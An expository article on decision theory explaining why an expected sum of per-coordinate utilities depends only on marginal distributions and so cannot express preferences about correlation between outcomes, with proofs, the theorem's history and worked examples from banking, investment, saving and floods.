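# Why additively separable utility cannot represent sensitivity to correlation between outcomes

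## What are additive utility, joint distributions and marginal distributions?

Additive utility is a way of valuing an outcome by scoring each of its parts separately and adding up the scores. Many economists call this "additively separable utility". They use it to value a life by adding up the utility of each year, and utilitarians use it to value a state of society by adding up the welfare of each person.

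An agent who ranks risky options by the expected value of such a sum considers how likely each part is to do well or badly, but not whether the parts do well or badly together. Suppose a country has two banks, each with a 10% chance of failing this year. If the banks hold the same assets, there may be a 10% chance that both fail and a 90% chance that neither does. If they hold opposite positions, there may be a 20% chance that exactly one fails and no chance that both do. A regulator with additive utility over the two banks is indifferent between these situations, so no additive function can represent the preferences of a regulator who thinks the first is worse.

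### Outcomes, gambles and expected utility

In this part of decision theory, an outcome is a list of n coordinates, written x = (x1, ..., xn). The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of someone looking for a flat who cares only about size, location and rent. The list (40 square metres, central, £500 a month) then describes everything about a flat that matters to that person. The mathematics is the same whether the coordinates are attributes of one thing (as with the flat), a person's income in successive years, the welfare of different people or the condition of different banks. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, mentions quantities of sugar and flour as one interpretation and the days of a week as another.

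Each thing should appear on the list only once. In the textbook's example, the flat-hunter scores a small central flat at −2 and a larger suburban one at 0, so prefers the suburban one. Suppose the flat-hunter then gives the central flat a point for its short commute and another for the later alarm clock, and takes two points off the suburban flat for the opposite reasons. The scores become 0 and −2, and the ranking flips even though the flats haven't changed, because location has been counted three times. Location and price can both be on the list even if central flats tend to cost more, because that tendency affects how likely each combination is and so belongs in the probabilities, not the scores.

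A gamble assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Many authors call this a "lottery", but Bacchus and Grove (2013) warn in *Graphical models for preference and utility* that the word can mislead. The probabilities may just express how confident someone is that each outcome will happen, without anyone having to draw numbers.

To rank gambles, decision theorists mostly use expected utility. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern starts from four conditions on an agent's preferences:

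- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- If one gamble is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

If the conditions hold, there is a function u that assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the probability of each outcome times its utility, summed over all the outcomes. The preferences determine u except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with a temperature scale.

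Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, describes how to measure utilities. The analyst assigns a utility of 1 to the best available outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. In Abbas's example the coordinates are salary, in units of $100,000, and days of vacation, with (4, 6) as the best outcome and (0, 0) as the worst. Someone who would swap a certain (2, 3) for the gamble only if the chance of (4, 6) were above 70 per cent gives (2, 3) a utility of 0.7. A person with the same tastes in salary and vacation who is more willing to take risks might give it 0.5. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities already reflect attitude to risk, because they come from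 choices between gambles, so they are not a measure of satisfaction to which the analyst later adds an attitude to risk.

Expected utility always adds the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, as the four conditions require. Additive utility instead adds across the coordinates within a single outcome, which the four conditions do not require. Abbas notes that these conditions place no major restriction on the form of u. An agent can satisfy all of them and still have a utility function in which the value of vacation depends heavily on salary.

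### Joint and marginal distributions

Take the smallest case in which correlation can appear. There are two coordinates, and each is either 0 (bad) or 1 (good), with a chance of one half. They might be a person's fortunes this year and next, or the fortunes of two people. That description leaves open how the two coordinates hang together, and here are three ways of completing it:

- Common coin: one toss settles both coordinates. Heads makes both of them 1 and tails makes both of them 0.
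- Independent coins: each coordinate has its own coin.
- Opposite sides of one coin: heads makes the first coordinate 1 and the second 0, and tails does the reverse.

| | Common coin | Independent coins | Opposite sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability of (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
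| Chance that x1 = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that x2 = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The upper four rows of each column give a joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of values. The bottom two rows give the marginal distributions, which are the probabilities for each coordinate regardless of the other's value. For example, the probability that x1 = 1 is the sum of the probabilities of the two outcomes in which it happens, (1, 1) and (1, 0). The name "marginal" comes from writing these totals in the margin of a table.

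The three joint distributions differ, but their marginals are identical. Someone who watched only one coordinate, over any number of repetitions, could never tell which arrangement was in use. Watching both reveals the difference, because the number of good coordinates is always one with opposite sides, either zero or two with the common coin, and zero, one or two with independent coins. The average number is one in every case.

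In this small example, the marginals determine everything about the joint distribution except one number, the probability q of (1, 1). Given q, the outcome (0, 0) also has probability q, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have probability 1/2 − q. The marginals allow any q from 0 to 1/2, and the three arrangements correspond to q = 1/2, q = 1/4 and q = 0. The number of undetermined values grows quickly with more coordinates. For ten coordinates with two values each, specifying all the marginals takes ten numbers, while specifying the joint distribution takes 1,023.

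For additive utility, "correlation" means everything about the joint distribution that the marginals leave out. The correlation coefficient captures only some of this. It is 1 when both coordinates come from the same coin, 0 when they come from independent coins, and −1 when they come from opposite sides of one coin. For two coordinates with two values each, the coefficient and the marginals together determine the joint distribution. With three coordinates, the coefficients can miss dependence. If two independent fair coins set the first two coordinates, and the third equals 1 exactly when they disagree, then each pair of coordinates has a correlation coefficient of zero, yet any two of them determine the third.

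### Sums for sure outcomes and sums for gambles

The statement "these preferences are additive" can mean two things, and the result about correlation holds for only one of them.

Additive utility may be a claim about sure outcomes, with no probabilities involved. A function that ranks sure outcomes is called a value function. Only the ranking matters, so any increasing transformation of the function, such as its logarithm if its values are positive, works equally well. For a sum to rank outcomes with three or more coordinates, trade-offs among any group of coordinates must not depend on the levels of the rest, according to Smith and Dyer (2021) in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*. A flat-hunter would break this condition by preferring a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500, but preferring the beach flat when both cost £400. No sum of separate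 scores for size, location and rent could produce both choices.

Many preferences that don't look additive still meet the condition. Smith and Dyer give the example of someone who values a life by multiplying its health quality, the square root of its length in years, and a function of yearly consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of three terms that ranks every life in the same order. Analysts use such sums on a large scale. In one study that Smith and Dyer discuss, analysts scored 43 system concepts for the US Air Force on 134 attributes and added up the results.

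With gambles there is no such freedom. Replacing a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function by its logarithm leaves the order of sure outcomes alone but generally changes the order of gambles, since the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average. So the fact that a sum ranks someone's sure outcomes does not settle which function ranks that person's gambles. It could be the sum itself, or it could be a curved function of the sum:

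u(x) = φ(v1(x1) + ... + vn(xn)), where φ is increasing.

Abbas works through a case with money in two successive years. The value function is x + βy, where β discounts the later payment. One person might have the utility −exp(−γ(x + βy)), where γ measures aversion to risk, and another log(x + βy). Both would choose between sure pairs of payments just as someone who maximised x + βy would, but neither has additive utility for gambles. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, model choice over time in the same way, applying a function φ to a discounted sum, so utility is additive only if φ is linear. The economist Robert Pollak calls a utility function "ordinally additive" if some increasing transformation turns it into a sum, as *[Paper Note] Additive von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions* (2024) explains.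 This is a much weaker property than additivity.

An example from Bacchus and Grove shows how much can hang on the difference. An agent cares about being healthy and being wealthy, and assigns a utility of 5 to having both, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to having neither. Shoham changes one number, the 5, to a 3. The utilities are then a plain sum, with 2 for health and 1 for wealth. Both versions put the four sure outcomes in the same order, so no choice between sure outcomes could tell the two agents apart. Now let the coins decide who is healthy and wealthy:

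| Expected utility | Common coin | Independent coins | Opposite sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilities 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Utilities 5, 2, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The agent with additive utilities is indifferent between the three arrangements because the expected value of a sum depends only on the marginal distributions. The other agent wants health and wealth together, so it strictly prefers the common coin. Shoham concludes that additivity for gambles is an arithmetic property, meaning that it depends on the sizes of the utilities and not just on their order.

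Additive utility means a utility function for gambles of the form u(x) = u1(x1) + ... + un(xn). The functions can differ, so that some coordinates weigh more than others, and they can be curved. For example, √x1 + √x2 is additive, and an agent with this utility function is averse to risk in each coordinate taken alone. The function √(x1 + x2) is not additive, because the square root is applied to the total. Additivity implies indifference to correlation only in this sense. Someone who holds only that a sum can rank sure outcomes can still care about correlation.

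Additive utility functions are popular because an analyst can assess each attribute separately. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a general utility function can require 1,024 separate numbers, while an additive one needs at most twenty. Additive functions also make problems much easier to solve, because the expected utility of a complicated gamble splits into small calculations. Andersen and colleagues describe the additive assumption in models of choice over time as "one of convenience".

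## Why does an expected sum of utilities ignore correlation?

The expected value of an additive utility function is a sum over both coordinates and outcomes, and the order of summation doesn't affect the total. Summing over outcomes first gives each coordinate's expected utility, which depends only on that coordinate's marginal distribution. Two gambles with the same marginals therefore have the same expected utility.

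### The expectation of a sum

With two coordinates, write p(x1, x2) for the probability of the outcome (x1, x2), and p1(x1) and p2(x2) for the marginal probabilities. The proof takes four lines:

1. The expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of p(x1, x2) × [u1(x1) + u2(x2)].
2. Multiplying out the bracket gives two sums over all outcomes, one of p(x1, x2) × u1(x1) and the other of p(x1, x2) × u2(x2).
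3. In the sum containing u1, group together the outcomes that share a value of x1. They have the factor u1(x1) in common, and their probabilities add up to p1(x1). What remains is the sum of p1(x1) × u1(x1) over the values of x1, which is the expected value of u1(x1).
4. Grouping by x2 turns the other sum into the expected value of u2(x2). So E[u1(x1) + u2(x2)] = E[u1(x1)] + E[u2(x2)].

The joint distribution drops out at line 3. With n coordinates, there are n sums instead of two, and each can be grouped in the same way.

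These lines all hold whether or not the coordinates are independent. The expectation of a product, however, generally depends on how its factors vary together. In the coin example from the previous section, the expected value of x1 + x2 is 1 under all three arrangements, while the expected value of x1 × x2 is 1/2 with the common coin, 1/4 with independent coins and 0 with opposite sides.

The proof needs each expected value to be finite. Suppose x1 is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and x2 always equals x1. If the utility function is x1 − x2, utility is always zero, but x1 and x2 each have an infinite expected value, so the difference between their expected values is undefined. This can't happen if there are finitely many outcomes or if each coordinate's utility is bounded.

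For the three coin arrangements, the expected utilities are:

- Common coin: 1/2 [u1(1) + u2(1)] + 1/2 [u1(0) + u2(0)].
- Opposite sides: 1/2 [u1(1) + u2(0)] + 1/2 [u1(0) + u2(1)].
- Independent coins: 1/4 of the utility of each of the four outcomes. Each of the numbers u1(1), u1(0), u2(1) and u2(0) appears in two of the outcomes, so its total weight is 1/2.

All three come to half the sum of the same four numbers, whatever those numbers are.

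### Why more curvature does not help

If an agent's utility is additive, even a very risk-averse agent is indifferent to whether losses are correlated. Sargent and Stachurski (2024) give a useful test case in *Dynamic Programming*. A worker takes a job for life, and each day's wage determines that day's consumption. The employer offers two pay schemes. Under one, a single coin toss on the first day decides whether the worker gets $10,000 or $1 a day for life. Under the other, the employer tosses a new coin every day to decide whether that day's wage is $10,000 or $1.

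With the single coin, a worker has an even chance of living on $1 a day for life, which is practically impossible with daily coins. But a worker who maximises the expected discounted sum of daily utilities values both schemes at βū/(1 − β), where β is the daily discount factor and ū is the average of u(1) and u(10,000). As Sargent and Stachurski point out, no utility function of this form can explain a strict preference between the schemes.

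We now make the daily utility function more concave, so that the worker is more averse to risk in each day's consumption. The table gives the sure daily wage that the worker would find just as good as each scheme.

| Utility of consuming c dollars in a day | One coin for life | A new coin every day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c | $5,000.50 | $5,000.50 |
| log c | $100 | $100 |
| −1/c | about $2 | about $2 |

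The last worker is so risk-averse that they would accept a sure $2 in place of a coin toss for $10,000, but they are still indifferent between the two schemes. Concavity of each ui lowers the value of a risky coordinate by the same amount however that coordinate relates to the others.

Part of the confusion is that "risk aversion" has more than one meaning when outcomes have several coordinates. Cardin and Ferretti contrast two definitions in *Some theory of bivariate risk attitude*. Under Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman's definition, a risk-averse agent always prefers getting the average of a risky pair for certain to getting the risky pair itself. Under the other, which Cardin and Ferretti trace to Bruno de Finetti and Scott Richard, a risk-averse agent prefers a 50-50 gamble between "first coordinate high, second low" and "first low, second high" to a 50-50 gamble between "both high"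 and "both low". An agent with utility √x1 + √x2 is risk-averse in Kihlstrom and Mirman's sense but indifferent between these two gambles.

The reverse can happen too, since the half-half definition puts no condition on attitudes to risk in a single coordinate. Suppose an agent's utility function is x1² + x2² + x1 + x2 − x1x2, for coordinates between 0 and 1. The agent likes risk in each coordinate alone, but values the common coin at 1.5 and opposite sides at 2.

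Curvature does affect an agent's attitude to correlation when it applies to the sum of utilities. If this sum ranks sure outcomes and the utility function for gambles is φ of the sum, the agent is averse to correlation exactly when φ is concave, according to *Decomposing the Cross Derivatives of a Multiattribute Utility Function into Risk Attitude*.

### Indifference to correlation forces utility to be a sum

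The converse is also true: an expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent to correlation must have additive utility. For two coordinates, it is enough that the agent is indifferent, for all values of x1, x2, y1 and y2, between

- a half-half gamble on (x1, x2) and (y1, y2), and
- a half-half gamble on (x1, y2) and (y1, x2).

In both gambles the first coordinate is equally likely to be x1 or y1, and the second is equally likely to be x2 or y2. The gambles differ only in how they pair the values. Setting their expected utilities equal and multiplying by two gives

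u(x1, x2) + u(y1, y2) = u(x1, y2) + u(y1, x2).

Now pick any outcome (r1, r2) as a fixed reference point and put it in place of (y1, y2). Rearranging gives

u(x1, x2) = u(x1, r2) + [u(r1, x2) − u(r1, r2)].

Since r1 and r2 are constants, the first term on the right depends only on x1, and the bracket depends only on x2. If we call them u1(x1) and u2(x2), then u(x1, x2) = u1(x1) + u2(x2). This holds even if the coordinates aren't numbers or u isn't continuous.

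The equation also provides a measure of how far a utility function is from being additive. Let D be the left side minus the right side, D = u(x1, x2) + u(y1, y2) − u(x1, y2) − u(y1, x2). In the coin example, where q is the probability of (1, 1), expected utility works out as

1/2 [u(1, 0) + u(0, 1)] + qD, with D = u(1, 1) + u(0, 0) − u(1, 0) − u(0, 1).

For the health-and-wealth agent with utilities 5, 2, 1 and 0, D is 2, so expected utility is 1.5 + 2q. If the 5 were a 3, D would be zero and expected utility would be 1.5 for every q.

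If u is smooth and the coordinates range over intervals, u is additive exactly when its cross-partial derivative ∂²u/∂x1∂x2 is zero everywhere. This derivative is the rate at which the marginal utility of one coordinate changes as the other increases. As (y1, y2) approaches (x1, x2), D divided by the product of the two step sizes approaches the cross-partial derivative, so if D is always zero, the derivative is too. Conversely, integrating the derivative over a rectangle gives D for its corners, so if the derivative is zero everywhere, D is always zero. The cross-partial derivative is zero for √x1 + √x2. For √(x1 + x2) it is −1/4 (x1 + x2)^(−3/2), which is negative because an extra unit of one coordinate adds less utility when the other is large.

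For n coordinates, we can turn a reference outcome r into x by changing one coordinate at a time. At each step after the first, we compare two half-half gambles, where i is the number of coordinates already changed. The first gamble gives either r with its first i + 1 coordinates changed or r itself. The second gives either r with its first i coordinates changed or r with only coordinate i + 1 changed. Each coordinate has the same marginal distribution in both gambles, so an agent who is indifferent to correlation must be indifferent between them. Changing coordinate i + 1 therefore adds the same utility after the first i changes as it does at r. Adding up these n − 1 equations makes u(x) equal to u(r) plus a separate contribution from each coordinate. The derivative condition becomes that the cross-partial derivative is zero for every pair of coordinates.

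Both proofs assume that every combination of values is possible. Otherwise, half-half gambles may not be a sufficient test. Suppose someone cares about city and occupation, and the first of three cities has openings only in teaching and nursing, the second only in nursing and law, and the third only in law and teaching. No two cities share both of their occupations, so no two different half-half gambles have the same marginals. The half-half condition therefore holds trivially for any utility function, including one that assigns 1 to teaching in the first city, nursing in the second and law in the third, and 0 to the other three combinations.

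That utility function isn't additive, but detecting this requires gambles with three outcomes. An equal chance of each of the three good combinations has the same marginals as an equal chance of each of the three bad ones, since every city and every occupation has probability 1/3 in both. Yet the first gamble has expected utility 1 and the second has 0. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, indifference between all gambles with the same marginals implies that u is a sum, even if some combinations are missing.

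### Where the theorem came from

In *On the Development of Utility Spaces for Multi-Goal Systems*, the operations researchers Pruzan and Jackson (1963) wanted to help managers who care about several things at once, such as profit, market share and customer goodwill. They showed that utility is a sum exactly when the marginal utility of each variable depends only on that variable's own level. They also noted that the analyst then needs only the marginal distributions, which is the easy direction of the result, and presented this as a saving in computation. They found it hard to imagine the condition holding for all possible outcomes, but thought it might be a good approximation near the firm's current position.

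Their condition concerns the slopes of a utility function that the analyst already has. Peter Fishburn's 1965 paper *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* replaced it with a condition on choices between gambles. The paper defined independence as indifference between certain pairs of gambles and proved that this implies the additive form for any number of coordinates. "Whole product sets" means that every combination of values is possible. The theorem does not require u to be continuous or differentiable.

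Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa brought the condition into applied decision analysis in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), under the name "additive independence". Coordinates are additively independent if preferences between gambles depend only on the marginal distributions. An analyst can check this by asking only about 50-50 gambles that include the reference outcome, because the proof uses no others.

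In Abbas's example of salary and vacation, a 50-50 gamble between the best outcome, (4, 6), and the worst, (0, 0), has an expected utility of 0.5. Additive independence requires the person to be indifferent between this gamble and a 50-50 gamble between (4, 0) and (0, 6), so u(4, 0) and u(0, 6) must add to 1. Someone who wants at least a decent salary or a decent vacation would probably prefer the second gamble, and an analyst could then rule out additive utility after a single question.

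Indifference in one such comparison doesn't generally establish additivity, but it does if the person's preferences among salary gambles are the same at every fixed level of vacation, and their preferences among vacation gambles are the same at every fixed salary. Keeney and Raiffa call this weaker property "utility independence". Under it, the utility function either is additive or includes a product term. A single indifferent pair rules out the product term, provided that the two salaries differ in utility and the two vacation levels do too.

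Scott Richard's 1975 paper *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* treated the same comparison as a question about attitudes to risk. It defined a kind of risk aversion that exists only when there is more than one coordinate, the preference for mixed outcomes over "both high or both low". Richard characterised three separable forms of utility function and proved that only one of them, a multiplicative form, has this kind of risk aversion, so the additive form does not. The proofs assumed smooth utility functions, and *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* later removed most of that restriction.

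In *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, Epstein and Tanny (1980) ask what it means for two variables to become more correlated. They call a utility function correlation-neutral if expected utility stays the same whenever a small probability ε moves from the two mixed outcomes to "both high" and "both low" (the correlation-increasing transformation). This shift changes expected utility by ε times D, so it tests the same thing as the half-half gambles. By their Theorem 4(c), u(x1, x2) is correlation-neutral if and only if it has the form a(x1) + b(x2). They credit Richard with a proof for the case where the cross-partial derivative exists. Fishburn's theorem, from his work on when scores can legitimately be added, had already covered the harder direction without that assumption and for any number of coordinates.

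The comparison itself may be older than all of these. Cardin and Ferretti credit de Finetti with proposing the two half-half gambles independently of Richard, in a 1952 article that appeared in English sixty years later as *On preferability*. They also credit him with the definition of risk aversion based on those gambles, but not with the theorem that indifference forces utility to be a sum, so their attribution gives no reason to date that theorem before 1965.

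De Finetti has another claim to priority from the same year that is easily confused with this one. Kadane and Bellone (2009), in *De Finetti on Risk Aversion*, examine Mark Rubinstein's statement that de Finetti formulated absolute risk aversion more than a decade before Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Absolute risk aversion concerns the curvature of utility in a single variable such as wealth, so it has no bearing on correlation.

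### What "cannot represent" means

Suppose an agent strictly prefers one gamble to another with the same marginals. By the theorem, no additive utility function can represent this preference, because every choice of the functions ui gives the two gambles equal expected utility.

In the example of the regulator with two banks, if each bank failure costs L, the expected cost is 0.2L whether the banks hold the same assets or opposite positions. Raising L from a billion dollars to a trillion makes the regulator willing to spend far more on preventing failures, but it doesn't make joint failure any worse relative to separate failures. Giving one bank more weight than the other doesn't either.

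Every additive model predicts indifference between the daily coin and the single coin for life, so if people prefer the daily coin, no choice of ui fits that preference better than another. By contrast, if a model with square-root utility understates how much people dislike risk within a year, an economist can fit the data better by switching to a logarithm.

Applying a curved function after taking the expectation doesn't make the result sensitive to correlation. The square root of E[u1(x1) + u2(x2)], for example, still depends only on the marginal distributions. Taking the square root before the expectation generally makes the result depend on the joint distribution. An expected-utility maximiser can be sensitive to correlation only if it combines the coordinates in some way other than addition before averaging over outcomes.

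The theorem applies relative to a particular list of coordinates. A regulator could add a third coordinate, "both banks fail", and attach an extra penalty to it. The expected sum of the three terms would then depend on correlation, because the probability that both banks fail depends on the joint distribution of the first two coordinates. But if 1 stands for failure, the third coordinate equals x1 × x2, so the regulator's utility contains a product and is not additive as a function of the two banks' outcomes.

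## When does correlation still matter to someone with additive utility?

Investors spread their money over many assets because the assets may not all fall together, and economists usually model these investors with a concave utility function. This is consistent with the theorem because the investor's utility function is not a sum over assets. Someone with additive utility can also care about correlation between incomes, floods or prices if the correlation changes the marginal distributions of the coordinates that the person ultimately values.

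### Assets that feed one total

Suppose an investor owns two shares, each equally likely to be worth $50 or nothing next year. The table compares the square root of total wealth with the sum of the square roots of the two shares' values.

| Expected utility | Common coin | Independent coins | Opposite sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √(x1 + x2) | 5 | 6.04 | 7.07 |
| √x1 + √x2 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

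The upper row describes the investor. A dollar from one share buys the same things as a dollar from the other, so her utility has only one coordinate, total wealth. The distribution of total wealth depends on how the shares move together. The lower row would suit a planner who adds the utilities of two people, each living on the proceeds of one share.

Epstein and Tanny show that if a risk-averse investor does best by holding both of two assets, the same is true when their returns are more negatively correlated. The best split also becomes more even if utility is quadratic or the returns are jointly normal. Otherwise it can move either way, because the change in correlation also changes how variable total wealth is. An investor who has sold one of the assets short, and so gains when its price falls, wants the two prices to move together.

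Inflation gives a less obvious example. An investor's consumption is wealth divided by the price level. Suppose wealth and the price level are each 1 or 2 with equal probability. If they rise and fall together, consumption is always 1. If they move in opposite directions, it is 2 or 1/2 with equal probability. An investor with utility √c prefers this gamble to the certain 1, and one with utility −1/c prefers the certain 1. An investor with utility log c is indifferent, because log(wealth/price) = log(wealth) − log(price), which is a sum over the two coordinates. Epstein and Tanny find more generally that investors who are more risk-averse than the logarithmic one want assets that pay well when prices are high, while less risk-averse investors want assets that pay well when prices are low.

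So whether someone's utility is additive depends on the choice of coordinates. Weirich (2015) makes a similar point in *Separability*, that the utilities of the parts may determine the utility of the whole under one way of dividing it but not another. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests a way to choose the division. If someone's preferences over a list of attributes aren't separable, the list probably leaves out something that the person wants for its own sake. For example, investors rarely want money from a particular share for its own sake.

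### Correlation that changes the marginals

Suppose someone lives for two periods and has utility √c1 + √c2, where c1 and c2 are consumption in the first and second periods. Income in each period is 4 or 0, with equal probability. Under a common shock, both incomes are 4 or both are 0, and under opposite shocks, exactly one is 4. In the second row of the table, the person can save and borrow freely at zero interest.

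| Expected utility | Common shock | Opposite shocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No saving or borrowing | 2 | 2 |
| Free saving and borrowing | 2 | 2.83 |

Without saving, consumption equals income, and each period contributes ½√4 = 1 to expected utility under either arrangement. With saving, a person facing opposite shocks always has 4 to spend over the two periods and consumes 2 in each, for a utility of 2√2. Under a common shock, the person has nothing to smooth and consumes either 4 in both periods or 0 in both.

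The person is still indifferent to correlation between c1 and c2. Saving has changed the marginal distributions of consumption, from an even chance of 4 or 0 in each period to a certain 2. An observer who looked only at income would think the person strongly disliked correlation. With the best use of saving, utility is √(2(x1 + x2)), a concave function of total income, as for the investor. The same numbers apply to two villagers who share their harvests equally, with people in place of periods.

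Correlation matters in a similar way when one town can rescue another. Suppose each of two towns has a 10% chance of a flood. A flooded town loses 20 people if the other town can send boats, and 100 if both are flooded. If the floods always coincide, expected deaths are 10% of 200, or 20. If they never coincide, expected deaths are 20% of 20, or 4. A planner who minimises expected deaths therefore has a strong reason to want the floods not to coincide, because each town still has a 10% chance of a flood but would lose 20 people instead of 100.

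Contagion makes losses more likely. If two farms each have an independent 10% chance of catching a disease from outside, and trade between them passes an infection on half the time, each farm's chance of infection is 10% + 90% × 10% × 50%, or 14.5%. An insurer with additive utility over the farms would pay to stop the trade because it adds 4.5 percentage points to each farm's risk. The same reasoning applies to failures that spread between banks. If the farms instead shared a single source of infection that left each with a 10% risk, the insurer would pay nothing to separate them.

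### Correlation as information

Correlation can also matter when the result for one coordinate helps someone decide what to do about another. For example, a company might have the right to drill in two oil fields. Each field has an even chance of containing oil worth $10 million, and drilling costs $6 million per field. The company maximises expected profit, which is a sum over the fields.

Drilling a field without further information loses $1 million on average. If the fields are independent, the company drills neither and makes nothing. If both fields have oil or neither does, it should drill the first, then drill the second only if the first has oil. The first well loses $1 million on average, but half the time it leads to a certain profit of $4 million on the second, so the company expects to make $1 million overall. It expects to make the same amount if exactly one field has oil, since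 it can then drill the second whenever the first is dry.

So the company likes positive and negative correlation equally and does worst with independence. An agent averse to correlation as such would like negative correlation best and positive correlation least. The marginal chances of oil are the same in all three cases, but the marginal distribution of profit from the second field differs. That profit is certain to be zero with independence, and it is $4 million half the time with either kind of correlation.

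Epstein and Tanny analyse a firm that installs its machinery now and hires workers next period, once it knows the price of its product and the wage. If the firm maximises expected profit, it dislikes correlation between the two. Suppose L workers produce 2√L units, and the price p and the wage w are each 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the firm had to hire in advance, its profit would be 2p√L − wL, which is a sum of one term in p and one in w. It would hire one worker and expect a profit of 1.5 whatever the correlation. If it can wait, it hires (p/w)² workers and makes a profit of p²/w. When the price and the wage move together, p/w is always 1, so waiting gains nothing and expected profit stays at 1.5. When they move in opposite directions, expected profit is 2.25, because the firm hires more workers when labour is cheap relative to the product and fewer when it is expensive. Epstein and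 Tanny add that if the firm were also averse to variation in profit, that aversion would favour correlation, since a high wage hurts less when the price is high too.

The saving example also contains some of this effect. If the two incomes are independent and the person knows both before consuming anything, expected utility is 2.41. If the second income stays unknown until it arrives, expected utility is only 2.18, because someone with no income in the first period can't borrow against a second income that may also be zero. With common or opposite shocks, the first income reveals the second. Early knowledge has value here only because it improves decisions, since a person with additive utility doesn't value it for its own sake.

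### Adding a coordinate for "everyone died"

None of this helps a planner who thinks that everyone dying is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, even after counting every effect on each person's chances. The planner could add a coordinate z, equal to 1 if everyone dies and 0 otherwise, and attach an extra penalty to it, as the regulator did with "both banks fail".

Utility is then a sum over the longer list, but only because z is defined to include the interaction between the deaths. The same method works for any preferences over yes-or-no coordinates. The agent who assigned 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone and 1 to wealth alone has additive utility once we add a third coordinate, "both healthy and wealthy", with a score of 2. With ten yes-or-no coordinates, adding 1,013 more (one for every combination of two or more) turns any utility function into a sum. We therefore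 can't infer anything about a planner's attitude to correlation from the additivity of their utility over such a list.

The theorem's condition, indifference between gambles with the same marginals, also becomes trivial. With two people, the probability of each death and the probability that both die determine the whole joint distribution, so no two different gambles agree on all three marginals. It is also impossible to vary z while keeping each person's fate fixed, so no one can check whether its value is independent of the rest.

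Still, some extra coordinates are legitimate. Weirich says that swapping one part of a whole for another of equal utility leaves the whole's utility unchanged, unless the new part interacts with the others to create an additional part. The last death in a population may do that, for instance by ending a language that only that population spoke. It is hard to tell whether an additional part is real or just a label for a pattern.

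John Broome discussed a closely related problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs his argument. Maurice chooses staying home over a trip to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home. These preferences look circular, but Maurice explains that staying home after turning down the mountains would be cowardly, which makes it a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome. With four outcomes instead of three, the circle disappears. Broome worries that if people may always redescribe outcomes like this, no choices can violate the ban on circular preferences. One of his remedies is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

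In cases of mass death, this rule lets a planner list the survival of a language or a body of knowledge separately, since it is plainly rational to care about such things. If nothing is lost except the individual lives, the rule can't settle the matter, because the dispute is about whether it is rational to care about the pattern of deaths. Mamou holds that standard decision theory assumes the description already includes whatever is relevant to the agent, and so doesn't determine which descriptions are legitimate. On that view, a planner who sincerely cares about z may include it, but can't then cite the resulting sum as evidence of indifference to correlation.

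Free redescription would also erase distinctions that ethicists find useful. In *Equality versus Priority*, Broome (2015) uses the form of the value function to distinguish two views that favour equality. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, adds up a separate value for each person, and egalitarianism does not. Broome describes two alternatives that prioritarians must rank as equally good while egalitarians must prefer one of them. If egalitarians could add a coordinate for the amount of inequality, their value function would be a sum too, and the two views would no longer differ in form.

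### Correlation between rival options

Economists also use "correlation" for a relation between two options of which the agent will get only one. Suppose a single roll of a die settles both of these bets:

| Number rolled | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A pays | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 |
| Bet B pays | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $1 |

Both bets give each prize from $1 to $6 the same chance, so every expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them, whether or not their utility is additive. Regret theory allows a preference, because it assumes people compare what they get with what the rejected option would have paid on the same roll. Someone who chooses A misses out on $1 five times in six, and someone who chooses B misses out on $5 once in six. If missing out on $5 hurts more than five times as much as missing out on $1, A is better.

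Shifting B's prizes by one more place gives a bet C that compares with B exactly as B compares with A. After six shifts the prizes are back where they started, so the same person prefers A to B, B to C and so on back to A. Lanzani (2023), in *Correlation Made Simple*, proves that transitivity, which rules out such cycles, is the von Neumann-Morgenstern condition that must be relaxed to let choices depend on correlation between options. A person can care about correlation between the coordinates of one option without giving up any of those conditions.

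Regret theory also depends on which prizes occur together, and the options' separate probabilities don't determine this. To apply a regret rule, *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), a comparison of rules for risky choice, follows the convention of treating the two lotteries as independent draws.

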